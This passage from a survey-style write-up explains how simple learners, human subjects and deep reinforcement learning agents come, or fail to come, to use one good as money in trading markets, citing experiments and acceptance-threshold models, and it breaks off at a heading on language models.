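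Two other runs show that stopping a test too early can lead someone to name the wrong goods as money. In a market with both a speculative and a fundamental equilibrium, agents were using the two goods that cost most to store as money at period 500, halfway through the original run. By period 1,000, they had nearly finished switching to the two cheapest to store. In QuantEcon's rerun, they switched within the first 50 periods.

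The other run had five goods and five types of agent. The agents mostly traded for the good they wanted or for one with a lower storage cost, but one type gave up a good with a storage cost of 1 for one with a storage cost of 9, then traded that for the good it wanted. So these programs could occasionally make Ben's discovery. But accepting a good with a higher storage cost is not always speculation. In QuantEcon's version, about a third of trades brought the agent neither the good it wanted nor one with a lower storage cost. Some of these trades were pointless, because the agent ate what it had received and made its own product again, ending the period exactly as if it had refused.

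### Programs that breed or copy strategies

Programs that judged whole strategies did better. A genetic algorithm scores many complete strategies, drops the weak ones, and combines parts of the strong ones into new strategies. Marimon and colleagues report in a footnote that Marimon and Miller tried such an algorithm in the market where the rule-scoring Bens ate their apples, and it reached the speculative equilibrium in 25 of 30 runs. This fits the explanation above, because the algorithm scores the whole strategy of accepting apples and taking them to a Cleo on everything it earns, and doesn't need to pass credit back one decision at a time.

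Duffy describes two later studies that varied the extra cost of storing apples. In *Money as a medium of exchange: An analysis with genetic algorithms*, Staudinger (1998) used 150 agents and found that they always reached the speculative equilibrium within 5,000 periods if the extra cost was small enough.

Başçı (1999), in *Learning by imitation*, returned to rule-scoring agents, using 60 of them, and tested two changes. The first lowered the storage cost of apples relative to chickens, and the second let some agents choose rules by how well they had worked across the whole population. Neither change alone had a significant effect on the speed of learning. With both, up to 89% of runs reached the speculative equilibrium within 1,000 periods. A plausible reason is that the lower storage cost makes it easier for an agent to notice that apples are worth accepting, and imitation then spreads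 the discovery.

Duffy points out that a genetic algorithm also lets agents share information in effect, because parts of one agent's successful strategy end up in another's. Laboratory subjects who aren't allowed to talk to each other can't share information this way, so they are a better guide to agents that learn separately. Agents whose designer pools their experience or copies the best performer are closer to Başçı's agents.

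### People in the same market

Ochs and Duffy (1999), in *Emergence of Money as a Medium of Exchange*, had people play the market. Duffy gives the results of five sessions in which apples should have circulated. The sessions had 18 or 24 people each, 108 in total, and each person kept the same role for about 100 rounds. After each round there was a 10% chance that the game would end and a new one would begin. Players earned 100 points for consuming the right good and lost 1 point for storing a toothbrush, 4 for a chicken and 9 for an apple. More points gave them a better chance of winning $10, on top of the $10 they received for taking part.

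With these numbers, a Ben loses 5 extra points per round by storing apples, but their better marketability is worth 12 to 15 points to him, so he should accept them whatever the other Bens do. The table shows how often people offered each trade.

| Offer | Theory | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben offers a chicken for apples | 100% | 23% | 37% |
| Ann offers apples for a toothbrush | 100% | 95% | 96% |
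| Cleo offers a toothbrush for a chicken | 0% | 20% | 16% |

Anns made the easy discovery almost immediately. In every session, Bens became more willing to take apples, but their second-half rate ranged from 18% to 65% across sessions. Some Bens never tried apples, while others started accepting them early and mostly continued. Few seemed to be mixing the two strategies by the end, so the 37% is better read as a minority of Bens using apples as money than as all Bens using them occasionally.

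Duffy notes that Brown (1996), in *Experimental evidence on money as a medium of exchange*, also found that people failed to speculate in this market. However, Hazlett (2003), in *A Search-Theoretic Classroom Experiment with Money*, reports that students in a classroom version spontaneously began to use one of the consumption goods as a medium of exchange.

Ochs and Duffy conclude that people mainly followed what had worked for them in the past and gave less weight to how easily each good could be traded. Past results would be a poor guide for a Ben because they are so noisy. If few others accept apples, a Ben who always takes them can expect to get about 22 toothbrushes in 100 rounds, compared with about 17 for one who never does. Extra storage costs cancel out the value of nearly two of the extra toothbrushes, and either total typically varies by about four depending on whom he happens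 to meet. Someone who relied on trial and error could easily finish a session without any clear sign that taking apples was better.

Other people's mistakes made the indirect route even harder to find. When a Cleo wrongly accepted a chicken, a Ben got his toothbrush without needing apples. With the second-half offer rates, the same kind of steady-state calculation gives apples an advantage of roughly 8 points, down from 12–15, compared with their extra storage cost of 5. Accepting apples was still slightly better. In a test where all agents learn at once, early mistakes by one type may likewise make it harder for another type to learn the value of a medium.

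Past payoffs can also keep people using a medium after they should have stopped. *Monetary Theory in the Laboratory* (Duffy, 1998) describes an experiment by McCabe in which people could buy perishable goods only with worthless tickets, and everyone knew that trading would end after six rounds. As in Jiang and colleagues' three-person market, nobody should have accepted a ticket, but people still used them after playing the game 10 to 20 times. Trade collapsed from the first round only when the same group came back for two more sessions, by which time they had played 45 games.

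### Making apples easier to discover

To find a market in which Bens would learn faster, Duffy first built a simple program that learned roughly as people had. It keeps a score for each of the two goods a Ben can hold. Swapping a chicken for a toothbrush adds 0.86 to the chicken's score, which is the discounted utility of the toothbrush minus the cost of storing the chicken. If a Cleo refuses the chicken, the program subtracts 0.81, the gain that Ben would have made if he had been holding apples. It updates the score for apples in the same way. If $x$ is the chicken's score minus the apples' score, Ben accepts apples with probability

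$$\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}.$$

He starts at 50%. One refusal by a Cleo raises this to 69%, one successful swap lowers it to 30%, and three successes in a row lower it to 7%. Early luck can therefore turn one Ben against apples and make another a regular user, the same split that appeared among people. In five simulated sessions of the original market, Bens' offers rose from 19% to 32%, close to the human figures.

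Duffy then simulated two changes to the market and tried both with people. The first increased the share of Cleos, with 6 Bens, 4 Anns and 8 Cleos. If everyone plays as the theory says, the advantage of apples in a large market with these proportions is about 28 points, up from 12. The second kept equal numbers but had a computer play all the Anns and Cleos correctly. Duffy also told the people playing Bens exactly which goods these computer players would accept. The table shows how often Bens offered to take apples in the first and second halves of the sessions.

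| Market | Simulated Bens | Human Bens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 19%, then 32% | 23%, then 37% |
| More Cleos | 40%, then 67% | 46%, then 64% |
| Computer-played Anns and Cleos | 62%, then 73% | 69%, then 71% |

Both changes seem to have helped, though the human results for each come from only two sessions, with 12 Bens in the first market and 16 in the second. The results also varied a lot between sessions. In the second half, the two sessions with more Cleos reached 48% and 79%, and the two with computer players reached 83% and 53%.

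When people traded with computer players, they accepted apples at a high rate from the start, and the rate barely changed, so practice did little. Those who accepted apples probably worked out the indirect route early from what they had been told about the other traders. Artificial agents might do the same if given a list of what each type of trader accepts, provided they can reason from it.

### Learning from a missed trade

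Lefebvre, Nioche and colleagues (2018), in *Contrasting temporal difference and opportunity cost reinforcement learning*, removed still more of the noise. Each of their 53 participants played a Ben in a separate market with 480 computer agents. All the agents, including the other Bens, traded correctly from the start. Each market ran for 200 rounds without restarting. Before every decision, a screen showed how many agents of each type held each good. Participants knew they were trading with a computer but not what strategies it used.

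They still accepted apples only 39% of the time, much closer to the rate in the original sessions than to Duffy's 71% with computer players. The two experiments differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that telling people what others will accept had a larger effect than making the others behave predictably.

Lefebvre and colleagues called participants speculators if they accepted apples more than half the time. By their averages, about 20 of the 53 did. At the first opportunity, 43% of speculators and 34% of the others accepted apples. At the last, 86% and 9% did. Sorting people by their overall behaviour guarantees some gap between the groups, but the gap grew from 9 to 77 percentage points, so speculators had learned to accept apples and the others to refuse them.

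To find out how, Lefebvre and colleagues fitted two learning models to each person's choices. The first is temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After acting, it receives a reward $r$, finds itself in a new situation $s'$, and updates the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right].$$

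The learning rate $\alpha$ controls how far the estimate moves, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose consumption is worth 1, chickens cost 0.04 to store and apples cost 0.09, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. At first, Ben values accepting apples at −0.09 and refusing them at −0.04, since he considers only storage. One day he accepts them anyway. He pays 0.09, and in the next round meets a Cleo with a toothbrush, a swap he values at $1 - 0.04 = 0.96$. His estimate for accepting apples becomes

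$$-0.09 + 0.25\,[\,-0.09 + 0.9 \times 0.96 + 0.09\,] \approx 0.13.$$

One good experience has made accepting look better than refusing. If he had instead met someone else with apples, the estimate would have fallen to −0.11. If he had never accepted apples, it would not have changed.

The second model, which is based on Duffy's program, also learns from missed trades. Lefebvre and colleagues call it opportunity-cost learning. The learner keeps a value $V(g)$ for holding each good $g$. When it succeeds in trading the good, it moves $V(g)$ towards the reward at the rate $\alpha$. When a swap does not happen, it uses

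$$V(g) \leftarrow V(g) + \omega\left[\,r - C - V(g)\,\right],$$

where $C$ is the most it could have expected from the same meeting if it had been holding the other good, and $\omega$ is a separate learning rate for these missed opportunities.

Suppose Ben offers his chicken to a Cleo and she refuses. He pays 0.04 in storage, and $C$ is 0.96, because she would have given him a toothbrush for apples. If his value for chickens started at −0.04 and $\omega$ is 0.21, the new value is

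$$-0.04 + 0.21\,[\,-0.04 - 0.96 + 0.04\,] \approx -0.24.$$

Chickens now look worse than apples, which are still at −0.09, even though he has never held an apple. If $\omega$ were only 0.05, chickens would fall to −0.088 and stay slightly ahead of apples. These two rates are the averages that Lefebvre and colleagues estimated for speculators and non-speculators. The groups did not differ significantly in how fast they learned from real rewards or in how randomly they chose.

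Opportunity-cost learning described people's choices about apples better than temporal-difference learning did. It reproduced the overall acceptance rate of 39%, while the temporal-difference model gave 35%. For speculators, who accepted apples 77% of the time, the two models gave 76% and 67%. The models fitted almost equally well across all choices, most of which did not involve apples. Lefebvre and colleagues fitted three parameters for each person to the same choices they used to test the models, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new people would be. They also accept that some people may have looked ahead as well as learned from missed trades.

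### What to look for in a learner

These results suggest four features to check when judging whether agents will find a medium that is costly to hold.

How much the agents explore matters most for those that learn only from what actually happens to them. In both of Lefebvre and colleagues' models, the learner accepts apples with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(v_{\text{refuse}}-v_{\text{accept}})/T}},$$

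where $v_{\text{refuse}}$ and $v_{\text{accept}}$ are its current values for the two choices, and the temperature $T$ controls how random its choices are. With Ben's starting values of −0.04 and −0.09, he accepts apples 42% of the time if $T$ is 0.15, but only 0.7% of the time if $T$ is 0.01. A learner of the second kind would probably refuse more than a hundred offers of apples before trying one. If the first attempt then went badly, it could be a long time before the next.

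The agent also has to care about rewards that come after the next storage cost. At the storage costs used in these experiments, accepting apples stops being worthwhile for a lone Ben once the discount factor falls below about 0.30, or 0.36 if all the other Bens accept them. A designer should check both the stated discount factor and how the learning rule treats delayed rewards, because Marimon and colleagues wanted agents that cared about their long-run average payoff but got agents that discounted almost all of a payoff's value from one period to the next.

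Learning from missed trades reduces the need for exploration, but it requires information. A Ben can regret not having apples only if he knows, or can work out, that the Cleo who refused his chicken would have taken them. This is easy to infer with three goods, but not with thirty unless traders announce what they want. A noticeboard of wants would make direct swaps easier to arrange, but it would also show every agent which goods are in demand and therefore worth holding to trade later.

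If agents can imitate each other, they don't all have to discover the indirect route themselves. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that money spread this way in human societies, with a few people discovering it and the rest copying them, but their experiment kept participants apart and so could not test the idea. Agents that share one set of learned behaviour, as many trained programs do, copy each other automatically. Sharing is not enough by itself, since the 50 Bens who shared a rule list in 1990 all kept eating their apples. But if the learning rule can recognise a delayed gain, testing agents one at a time could badly overestimate how long a whole population will take to start trading in apples.

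## Deep reinforcement learning agents that trade

Simple learners in Kiyotaki and Wright's market often settle on a good that is easy to store as money, but the software pairs them up, and they only have to accept or refuse each swap. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with many layers chooses the agent's actions. Researchers usually put these agents in worlds where they have to find the goods, find each other and discover that they can trade. The agents often don't learn to trade, and without trade they can't invent money.

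### Learning to trade in Fruit Market

An agent in Fruit Market sees a 15-by-15 patch of coloured squares, the fruit it is carrying, its hunger level, its own offer and the offers of players within four tiles. Before training, it does not know what any of these inputs mean. Johanson and colleagues gave each of 16 agents its own network, so training one did not update the others. Each agent trained for about 800 million steps, or 800,000 episodes.

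The trading actions make exchange fairly easy to discover. An offer stays open while the agent walks around, so two agents don't have to make matching offers at the same moment. The software also completes swaps when offers overlap without matching exactly, and it gives priority to the most generous offers. An agent that offers two apples for a banana can trade with one that asks for only one apple, and then gives up only one. When Johanson and colleagues required offers to be exact opposites, almost no trade developed in 4 of 14 settings with different supplies of fruit.

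Under the normal rules, Apple Farmers learned to pick apples and trade them for bananas, and Banana Farmers did the reverse. With equal numbers of trees, the agents first swapped one apple for one banana, then two for two, briefly three apples for two bananas, and finally three for three. They eventually made about 250 exchanges per episode.

### Why agents that like fruit may never trade it

This trade depended on a seemingly unrelated penalty. An agent that goes 30 steps without eating loses a point per step until it eats. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, but when Johanson and colleagues removed it, trade almost never developed.

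Agents have trouble learning to trade because they learn to eat first. Once eating has brought a reward, training makes an agent eat whatever it picks, leaving it nothing to offer. Making an offer with no fruit has no effect, so the agent can't learn what offers do. It also learns to pick the fruit it likes, even though it harvests that fruit slowly, instead of the fruit others would want from it. The threat of hunger gives it a reason to carry some spare, easily picked fruit, and eventually it makes an offer while holding some.

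To separate these two problems, Johanson and colleagues removed the hunger penalty and prevented farmers from harvesting their favourite fruit. Trade then developed, but later than with the penalty. This suggests that picking the wrong fruit had been preventing trade, while eating everything at once mainly delayed it.

Johanson and colleagues point out that this difficulty cannot arise with coins that can only be spent. An inedible object may therefore have an advantage as money among agents like these, because they will still have it when they first try making an offer. But they would still need a reason to accept it.

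Raising the penalty for walking from 0.25 to 1 point per tile also largely ended trade. With an older learning algorithm, half the agents never did better than they would have by standing still and starving, and the population didn't learn to trade. When Johanson and colleagues replaced offers with actions for giving fruit away or dropping it on the ground, agents tried these actions briefly and then stopped. Giving away an apple brings no reward unless the recipient has already learned to give something back.

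A designer should therefore be careful about drawing conclusions from a run in which no trade appears, because a different algorithm, or a small penalty added for another purpose, could change the result.

### How prices respond

Once agents could trade, their prices followed scarcity. Doubling the number of apple trees lowered the price of an apple from one banana to about two-thirds of a banana. The rewards did not force this change, because an Apple Farmer gains even at the worst price the rules allow, where it gives up three apples worth 3 points to it in total and gets one banana worth 8.

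The agents responded less well to changes in taste. Making apples up to five times as rewarding for Banana Farmers raised neither the price of apples nor the number produced. Each of these results comes from one population trained once, so chance may explain some of the irregularities.

In another experiment, Johanson and colleagues added a trading post that always bought and sold fruit at a fixed price. When the post stood in the middle of the map, agents used its price even when they traded with each other. They also traded heavily under the higher penalty for walking that had otherwise nearly ended trade. An operator who sets up a similar dealer in a market with more goods should consider which good it always accepts, because agents would have a guaranteed buyer for that good and so a reason to hold it even if they had no use for it.

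### Carrying fruit to resell

Resale developed on a map with an apple-rich region, a banana-rich region and a neutral region between them. Thin walls kept agents in their own regions but let them trade across the border. The price was about three apples for two bananas on one side and about two apples for three bananas on the other. When the walls were too thick to trade across, the gap widened to three apples for one banana in one region and one apple for three bananas in the other. Without walls, agents traded one apple for one banana everywhere.

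Agents in the neutral region were well placed to buy in one region and sell in the other, but at first none did, because they could pick enough fruit to sell. Johanson and colleagues then trained a new population with a quarter as many trees in the neutral region. Five of the eight agents there learned to buy fruit for resale, one of them late in training.

Suppose a neutral Apple Farmer has two bananas, which would bring it 16 points if eaten. At this population's most common prices, it could instead trade them for six apples at one border, then trade the apples for nine bananas at the other. Those nine bananas would be worth 72 points, minus the points lost by walking. The two Apple Farmers that learned this early got just over half of their apples through trade and earned 22% more than the other two. Banana Farmers that resold bananas earned 32% more than those that didn't.

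This is indirect trade, because the Apple Farmer gives up its favourite fruit for one it will mostly trade away. Like Ben taking apples in Kiyotaki and Wright's market, it accepts an immediate loss for a later gain. Many people never discovered Ben's strategy, but they had about 100 rounds to learn it, while these agents had hundreds of thousands of episodes. So designers shouldn't assume that deep learners can't learn indirect trade.

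The resold fruit did not become money, though. Apple Farmers carried apples and Banana Farmers carried bananas, so the resellers did not converge on one good. Their customers also wanted the fruit to eat, so nobody had to accept it merely because somebody else would accept it later. The resellers' profit depended on a price gap between regions.

### Too few goods for money to matter

Money would have been of little use in Fruit Market anyway, since the two types of farmer want each other's fruit and there is only one exchange ratio. Neither fruit rots, and farmers can carry both without penalty, so neither is better for storing wealth.

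Adding goods would make money more useful but trade harder to learn. If each offer swaps up to three units of one good for up to three of another, there are 18 possible offers with two goods, 54 with three and 810 with ten. Johanson and colleagues tried having agents build an offer by adding or removing one unit at a time. This design needs only two actions per good, but trade developed in just 4 of 14 runs.

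A common medium would also make this learning problem smaller. If every trade exchanged the same good for one of the other nine, agents would need 162 kinds of offer instead of 810. An agent would get most of this benefit only after the others had adopted the same good, so the benefit gives the first agent little reason to start.

### Exchange without a trading action

Johanson and colleagues' agents failed to learn to trade by dropping fruit, but agents in a different world succeeded. *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Garbus and Pollack, 2023) describes four agents that forage on a grid with fruits on one side and greens on the other. The agents can pick up food or put half a unit down, but they have no action for offering, giving or swapping it. At each step they automatically eat a tenth of a unit of each food they carry.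 They earn 1 point for eating both foods together and only 0.1 for eating one, so an agent with plenty of fruit but no greens has a strong incentive to get some.

Day and night alternate every 24 steps. At night, an agent can lose up to 10 points per step unless it stays by a campfire in the centre. During the day, agents have time to empty one patch of food, but not to visit both sides of the map and return before dark. They therefore spend the night crowded into a three-by-three square, often next to an agent with the other food.

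After learning to return to the fire, the agents spent about 45,000 rounds of training just waiting there until morning. Then they began to exchange very small amounts of food. In four of five runs, they eventually formed two pairs and exchanged about nine fruits and nine greens over three nights. Reliable trade took up to four days of computing to develop.

Garbus and Pollack argue that the campfire made this possible by bringing the same agents together repeatedly with nothing else to do. Agents in training sometimes act at random, so they occasionally dropped food, and those that got something in return learned to do it again. Agents did not learn to exchange food reciprocally when the night penalty was weaker, nor in ten days of training with no penalty.

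However, the strong penalty also stopped agents from collecting both foods themselves. Weakening it reduced both the need to trade and the time agents spent together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each mattered. Automatic eating probably also helped, because these agents, unlike Fruit Market's, could not eat all their food at once and have nothing left to trade. But it did not produce trade without a night penalty.

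The agents also learned to protect themselves from cheating, which the software does for them in Fruit Market. Partners stood on separate squares, each put down half a unit of food, and then they changed places. Exchanging food on a single square would have been simpler, but standing apart gave each agent time to recover its own food if the other gave nothing or took its food back. Garbus and Pollack took control of each agent in turn and tried to cheat its partner in both ways, but failed every time.

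The agents were less careful about outsiders. When Garbus and Pollack made agents interfere with the opposite pair, the interfering agents stole food from seven of the eight pairs.

In the fifth run, one agent gathered both foods for itself. Of the other three, two had fruit and one had greens, so one fruit holder had no trading partner. The agent with greens learned to leave some of them a few squares away. The extra fruit holder went to collect them, and the other two traded without interference. When Garbus and Pollack prevented the agent from leaving greens out, the extra fruit holder got in the way of the exchange and tried to grab the food.

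Garbus and Pollack compare this to "tolerated theft", in which animals or people let others take food that isn't worth defending. It could also be described as giving greens in return for the recipient staying away. In a log of transfers, the greens would look like a gift, so a designer who looks only for goods exchanged for goods would miss this arrangement.

None of this amounted to money. There were again only two foods, and each swap directly gave both agents what they lacked. The agents' willingness to trade also depended on the partner, whereas money needs wider acceptance. When Garbus and Pollack kept an agent's usual partner away from the fire, the agent's trade with the other pair ranged from nothing to nearly the normal amount.

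Designers cannot rule out trade just by leaving out a trading action. Agents may still learn to exchange goods if they can put them down where others can pick them up.

### Worlds that supply the money

Deep learning agents in the *AI Economist*, a simulation built to find good tax policies, don't have to invent money because the simulation includes coins. *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024) explains that the agents gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. To trade, an agent bids a number of coins for one unit of wood or stone, or sets an asking price in coins to sell one. The software completes the sale if the bid is at least as high as the asking price.

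Every trade has coins on one side, so agents learn to use them without having to choose them over another good. Agents also earn coins by building houses, and they are rewarded for holding coins, so coins are worth having even if nobody else would accept them. Their use of coins is therefore poor evidence that agents would accept a worthless token.

The agents also all use the same learned behaviour, unlike those in Fruit Market. Johanson and colleagues note that this makes a shared practice, such as a standard price, easier to discover.

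Neural MMO, another research world that Garbus and Pollack describe, has 161 item types and several professions that need each other's products. Such variety could make barter difficult, but the designers supplied gold for buying and selling.

A smaller experiment in *History Matters* (2026) shows more directly what a supplied currency can do. Two simple learners take turns deciding whether to accept a small loss to give the other a large benefit. Without money, both always refuse. When given money, as balances they can transfer to each other, they learn to help. Because the experiment supplies the money, they only have to learn how to use it.

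### What is still untested

Each of these worlds had either too few goods or a ready-made currency, so none of them tested whether deep learners would turn an ordinary good into money. The absence of commodity money in them is therefore not evidence that deep learners would fail to develop it.

Johanson and colleagues report some negative results on narrower questions. For example, their agents did not trade by giving or dropping fruit. The agents also did not resell fruit when the neutral region had at least half its normal number of trees, or when there were no walls between regions.

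The notebook *Money as a Medium of Exchange* provides a more suitable test, using Kiyotaki and Wright's three-good market. Its agents learn the way DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo does, by combining a neural network with tree search, which explores possible sequences of moves before choosing one. Searching ahead could help an agent in Ben's position discover that apples lead to a toothbrush before it has accepted any. The notebook is therefore more relevant to agents that plan ahead than to agents like Johanson and colleagues', which have to learn from the trades they actually make.

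A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no report of deep learners inventing a currency by trial and error in a market with three or more goods and no double coincidence of wants. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist.

Related work suggests that a designer should not rely much on this gap. In *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model*, Chen, Cont and colleagues (2025) put deep learners in a model of a whole economy and found that they could learn all of its equilibria, including those that are not locally stable. If this is also true in trading markets, deep learners could still settle on a currency that simpler learners do not.

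The result of a test may also depend on the agents' discount factor, which sets how much they value future rewards. In *Emergence and collapse of money in a trade system*, Shinohara simulated simpler reinforcement learners and found that money appeared only within a certain range of discount factors. Agents with low discount factors kept to barter. Money emerged as the discount factor rose, but above a certain value it suddenly collapsed and the agents moved to a system of reciprocity. A designer who tests only one discount factor could therefore miss a currency that would appear at a slightly higher or lower one.

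## How a population settles on one medium

A learner that discovers indirect trade accepts some object in order to trade it away later, but the object becomes a currency only if enough other agents accept it too. The number needed depends on how hard it is to barter. Kiyotaki and Wright worked this out in *A Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics* (1993), using a market with many goods and a worthless token that was simpler than their three-good market of 1989.

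### The acceptance threshold

Suppose that a random trader has something Ann wants with probability $x$, and wants Ann's apples with the same probability, whatever that trader has to offer. Direct barter then succeeds in a share $x^2$ of her meetings. If she holds a token that a share $P$ of traders accept, she only needs to meet someone who has what she wants and takes tokens, which happens in a share $Px$ of meetings. She can hold one object at a time, so to get a token she must give up her apples. This pays if

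$$Px > x^2, \quad \text{that is, if } P > x.$$

The acceptance threshold is therefore $x$. If $x$ is 0.5, barter works in 25% of meetings. A token that 40% of traders accept works in 20%, so Ann should refuse it, but one that 60% accept works in 30%. If $x$ is 0.1, barter works in 1% of meetings, and a token that 20% of traders accept works twice as often. A token needs fewer acceptors to catch on in a more specialised economy because a low $x$ reduces the chance of barter twice, once for each trader's wants, but reduces the chance of a purchase with tokens only once.

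There are three equilibria. If everyone accepts tokens, each agent does best by accepting them. If nobody does, a token buys nothing, and each agent does best by refusing. A few agents trying tokens don't upset this second equilibrium. For example, if $x$ is 0.5 and a quarter of traders start accepting tokens, each of them does worse than by bartering and has a reason to stop. In the third equilibrium, exactly a share $x$ of traders accept tokens, and everyone is indifferent between accepting and refusing. This equilibrium is unstable because accepting becomes the better choice for everyone if the share rises slightly above $x$, and the worse choice if it falls slightly below.

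Partial acceptance is more likely to be temporary. Bonetto and Iacopetta calculate paths along which only some agents prefer tokens for a period before everyone does. They also cite Renero's proof that no equilibrium path in the 1989 market converges to a steady state in which agents randomise.

Learning agents can cross a low threshold by accident. An agent that has learned to refuse tokens, but one time in ten picks at random between accepting and refusing, still accepts 5% of the tokens it is offered. That is enough to make tokens worth accepting when $x$ is below 0.05, but far too little when $x$ is 0.5.

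Useful goods have a bigger head start than tokens, because people who want to use them accept them anyway. Suppose the typical good appeals to 10% of traders and cigarettes appeal to 15%. An agent with cigarettes can then barter successfully in 1.5% of meetings, compared with 1% for an agent with a typical good. If cigarettes cost little to store, this makes them worth taking for resale even before anyone treats them as money. A designer who forbids tokens therefore removes the kind of money that is hardest to get started.

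### When accepting costs something

So far, taking a token has cost Ann only the chance to barter her apples. Usually she also has to produce something for the buyer now and wait for her reward. Rupert and colleagues add a production cost $c$. If agents have one meeting per period on average and what Ann wants is independent of what her partner wants, their threshold becomes

$$\hat{P} = x + \frac{rc}{x(1-M)(u-c)},$$

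where $u$ is the utility of consuming, $r$ is the rate at which agents discount each period, and $M$ is the share of agents holding tokens. The extra term grows as $x$ falls, because in a very specialised economy the seller waits a long time to spend the token.

They also analyse agents that can hold a token alongside their own good, and so can still barter. If production is free, these agents lose nothing by accepting a token, so they should accept one if there is any chance that someone else will take it. The table compares the cases for $u = 3$, $c = 1$, $M = 0.2$ and a discount rate of 1% per period.

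| Chance that a trader has what one wants | Threshold, free production | Threshold, costly production | Threshold, costly production and separate room for a token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 51% | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 64% | 63% |

Specialisation therefore makes a currency easier to start only up to a point. With these numbers, the one-object threshold is lowest when $x$ is about 0.08. At 0.01, tokens would be far better than barter once everyone used them, but almost two-thirds of agents would have to accept them first. Spare inventory makes the most difference in the least specialised market, where it cuts the threshold from about half of agents to a fortieth. Many simulation designers give agents spare inventory without considering that it makes a currency easier to start.

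An object can also be too attractive to circulate. Rupert and colleagues find that agents may use a token even if it costs something to store, but if holding it is rewarding enough, they accept it and never spend it.

The threshold doesn't guarantee a single medium, either. Kiyotaki and Wright find that several tokens can circulate in the same economy. Several objects can also each remain below the threshold when agents back different ones, even if they would gladly use any of them.

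### Converging with almost no information

*Coordination over a unique medium of exchange under information scarcity* (Nioche, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people could converge on one good when they knew almost nothing about the market. Its three-good version had the same circle of wants as Ann, Ben and Cleo's, but all goods were equally easy to store. In each round, participants chose which good to ask for in exchange for the one they held, and the software sent them to a market for that pair. They then learned only whether their own swap had gone through.

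All the goods were equally easy to hold, so Nioche and colleagues favoured one by changing the mix of traders. In our terms, they wanted toothbrushes to become money, so they doubled the number of Anns, the only type that neither makes toothbrushes nor wants to use them. This probably works because more Anns then compete to swap apples directly for chickens, and their repeated failures give them a reason to try something else.

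Sixty-six people played for 50 rounds. Thirty people were in a group with equal numbers of Anns, Bens and Cleos, and 36 were in a group with 18 Anns, 9 Bens and 9 Cleos. In the last third of the rounds, Anns in the uneven group used toothbrushes as a medium of exchange more often than chance, and significantly more often than Anns in the even group (p = 0.031).

The method failed with four goods, in a game played by another 100 people, 40 in an even group and 60 in an uneven one. Two types of trader could now have used the favoured good as a medium, and neither did so significantly more in the uneven group (p = 0.056 and 0.333). There was only one group of each kind, so the first of these results in particular could have been significant with different people.

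Simulated learners had settled on one medium with both three and four goods. Each learner estimated how often each swap succeeded and converted that into an expected wait. If swapping apples for chickens works one time in ten, the expected wait is ten rounds. If swapping apples for a toothbrush works every second time and a toothbrush for chickens every third time, the expected wait is 2 + 3 = 5 rounds, so the learner trades for a toothbrush first. When Nioche and colleagues fitted this program to people's choices, it failed to settle on a medium with four goods over 50 rounds, as people had, but succeeded over 500. A test with more goods may need to be much longer.

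These learners had a large advantage because they already knew that two swaps could be chained and how to add up the waits. Many reinforcement learners have to discover that as well.

### Deep learners that prefer different conventions

Agents may prefer different conventions. Cleo, for example, wants everyone to use toothbrushes as the medium because she makes them. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied such conflicts among 24 deep learners, each with its own network, in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. "Model-free" means the agents learn from past rewards and do not plan ahead.

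The map had 685 berry plants in five colours. Agents could eat ripe berries or replant unripe ones in another colour. Berries ripened faster the more there were of the same colour, so all the agents gained from settling on a single colour. But each agent got a reward of 2 for eating its favourite colour and 1 for any other, so agents with different favourites gained most from different colours.

With four groups of six, each with a different favourite colour, the agents kept replanting over each other's work and ate little. In a run with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4, the largest group, 46% of the population, preferred red. Each group planted its own colour at first, but red gradually prevailed as one of the smaller groups began to plant it, and later another. So agents that learn only by habit can give up the convention they prefer for one with more support.

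Even when all 24 agents had the same favourite, they stopped replanting once about 58% of the berries were one colour. Each preferred to eat and leave the planting to others. Agents are less likely to stall like this when settling on money, because an agent that accepts a good medium gets most of the benefit itself through an easier next trade.

Two other results probably do carry over. When the map began with only yellow berries, the agents left it that way even if all of them preferred red, so a poor convention can last because it came first. When the groups were equal in size, making one colour brighter was enough to make it dominant. Deep learners that see the world as pixels might likewise pick a currency for its appearance, which could not be predicted from storage costs.

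The agents were also slow to change. In one version, Köster and colleagues drew a new set of 24 players from 12 networks for each episode, so the largest group varied. The agents never learned to switch to the colour that suited the players in the current episode.

### Rules that bring a delayed cost forward

Learning to accept a medium is hard partly because the reward comes late. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied a similar delay in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using a poisonous berry. Eating it had no immediate ill effect, but 100 steps later it cut the reward for each further berry from 4 points to 1. The twelve agents, who played eight at a time, never learned to avoid it on their own.

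The agents did learn to avoid the berry when eating it was taboo. An agent that ate it looked a different colour to the others, who could then earn 15 points by zapping the offender, which lost 35. The agents first became good at punishing, and only then learned to avoid the berry. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, made them learn faster because it gave them more practice at punishing. With the second taboo, the group's total reward was higher in the middle of training, but not by the end.

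The researchers wrote both taboos into the environment, so the result isn't evidence that agents invent norms, but it suggests that agents can learn to follow an arbitrary rule about an object if others react quickly when the rule is broken. For instance, if agents learned to shun any trader that refused apples, traders might learn to accept apples long before they could trace the benefit of doing so through two later trades.

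Agents can sometimes cope with delay without any such rule. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) mentions an earlier study in which agents learned to take turns cleaning a river, as people did. Turn-taking resembles money in that an agent works now and benefits later when others work. But money has to work among strangers too, not only among familiar partners who can take turns.

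### Language models that agree on names

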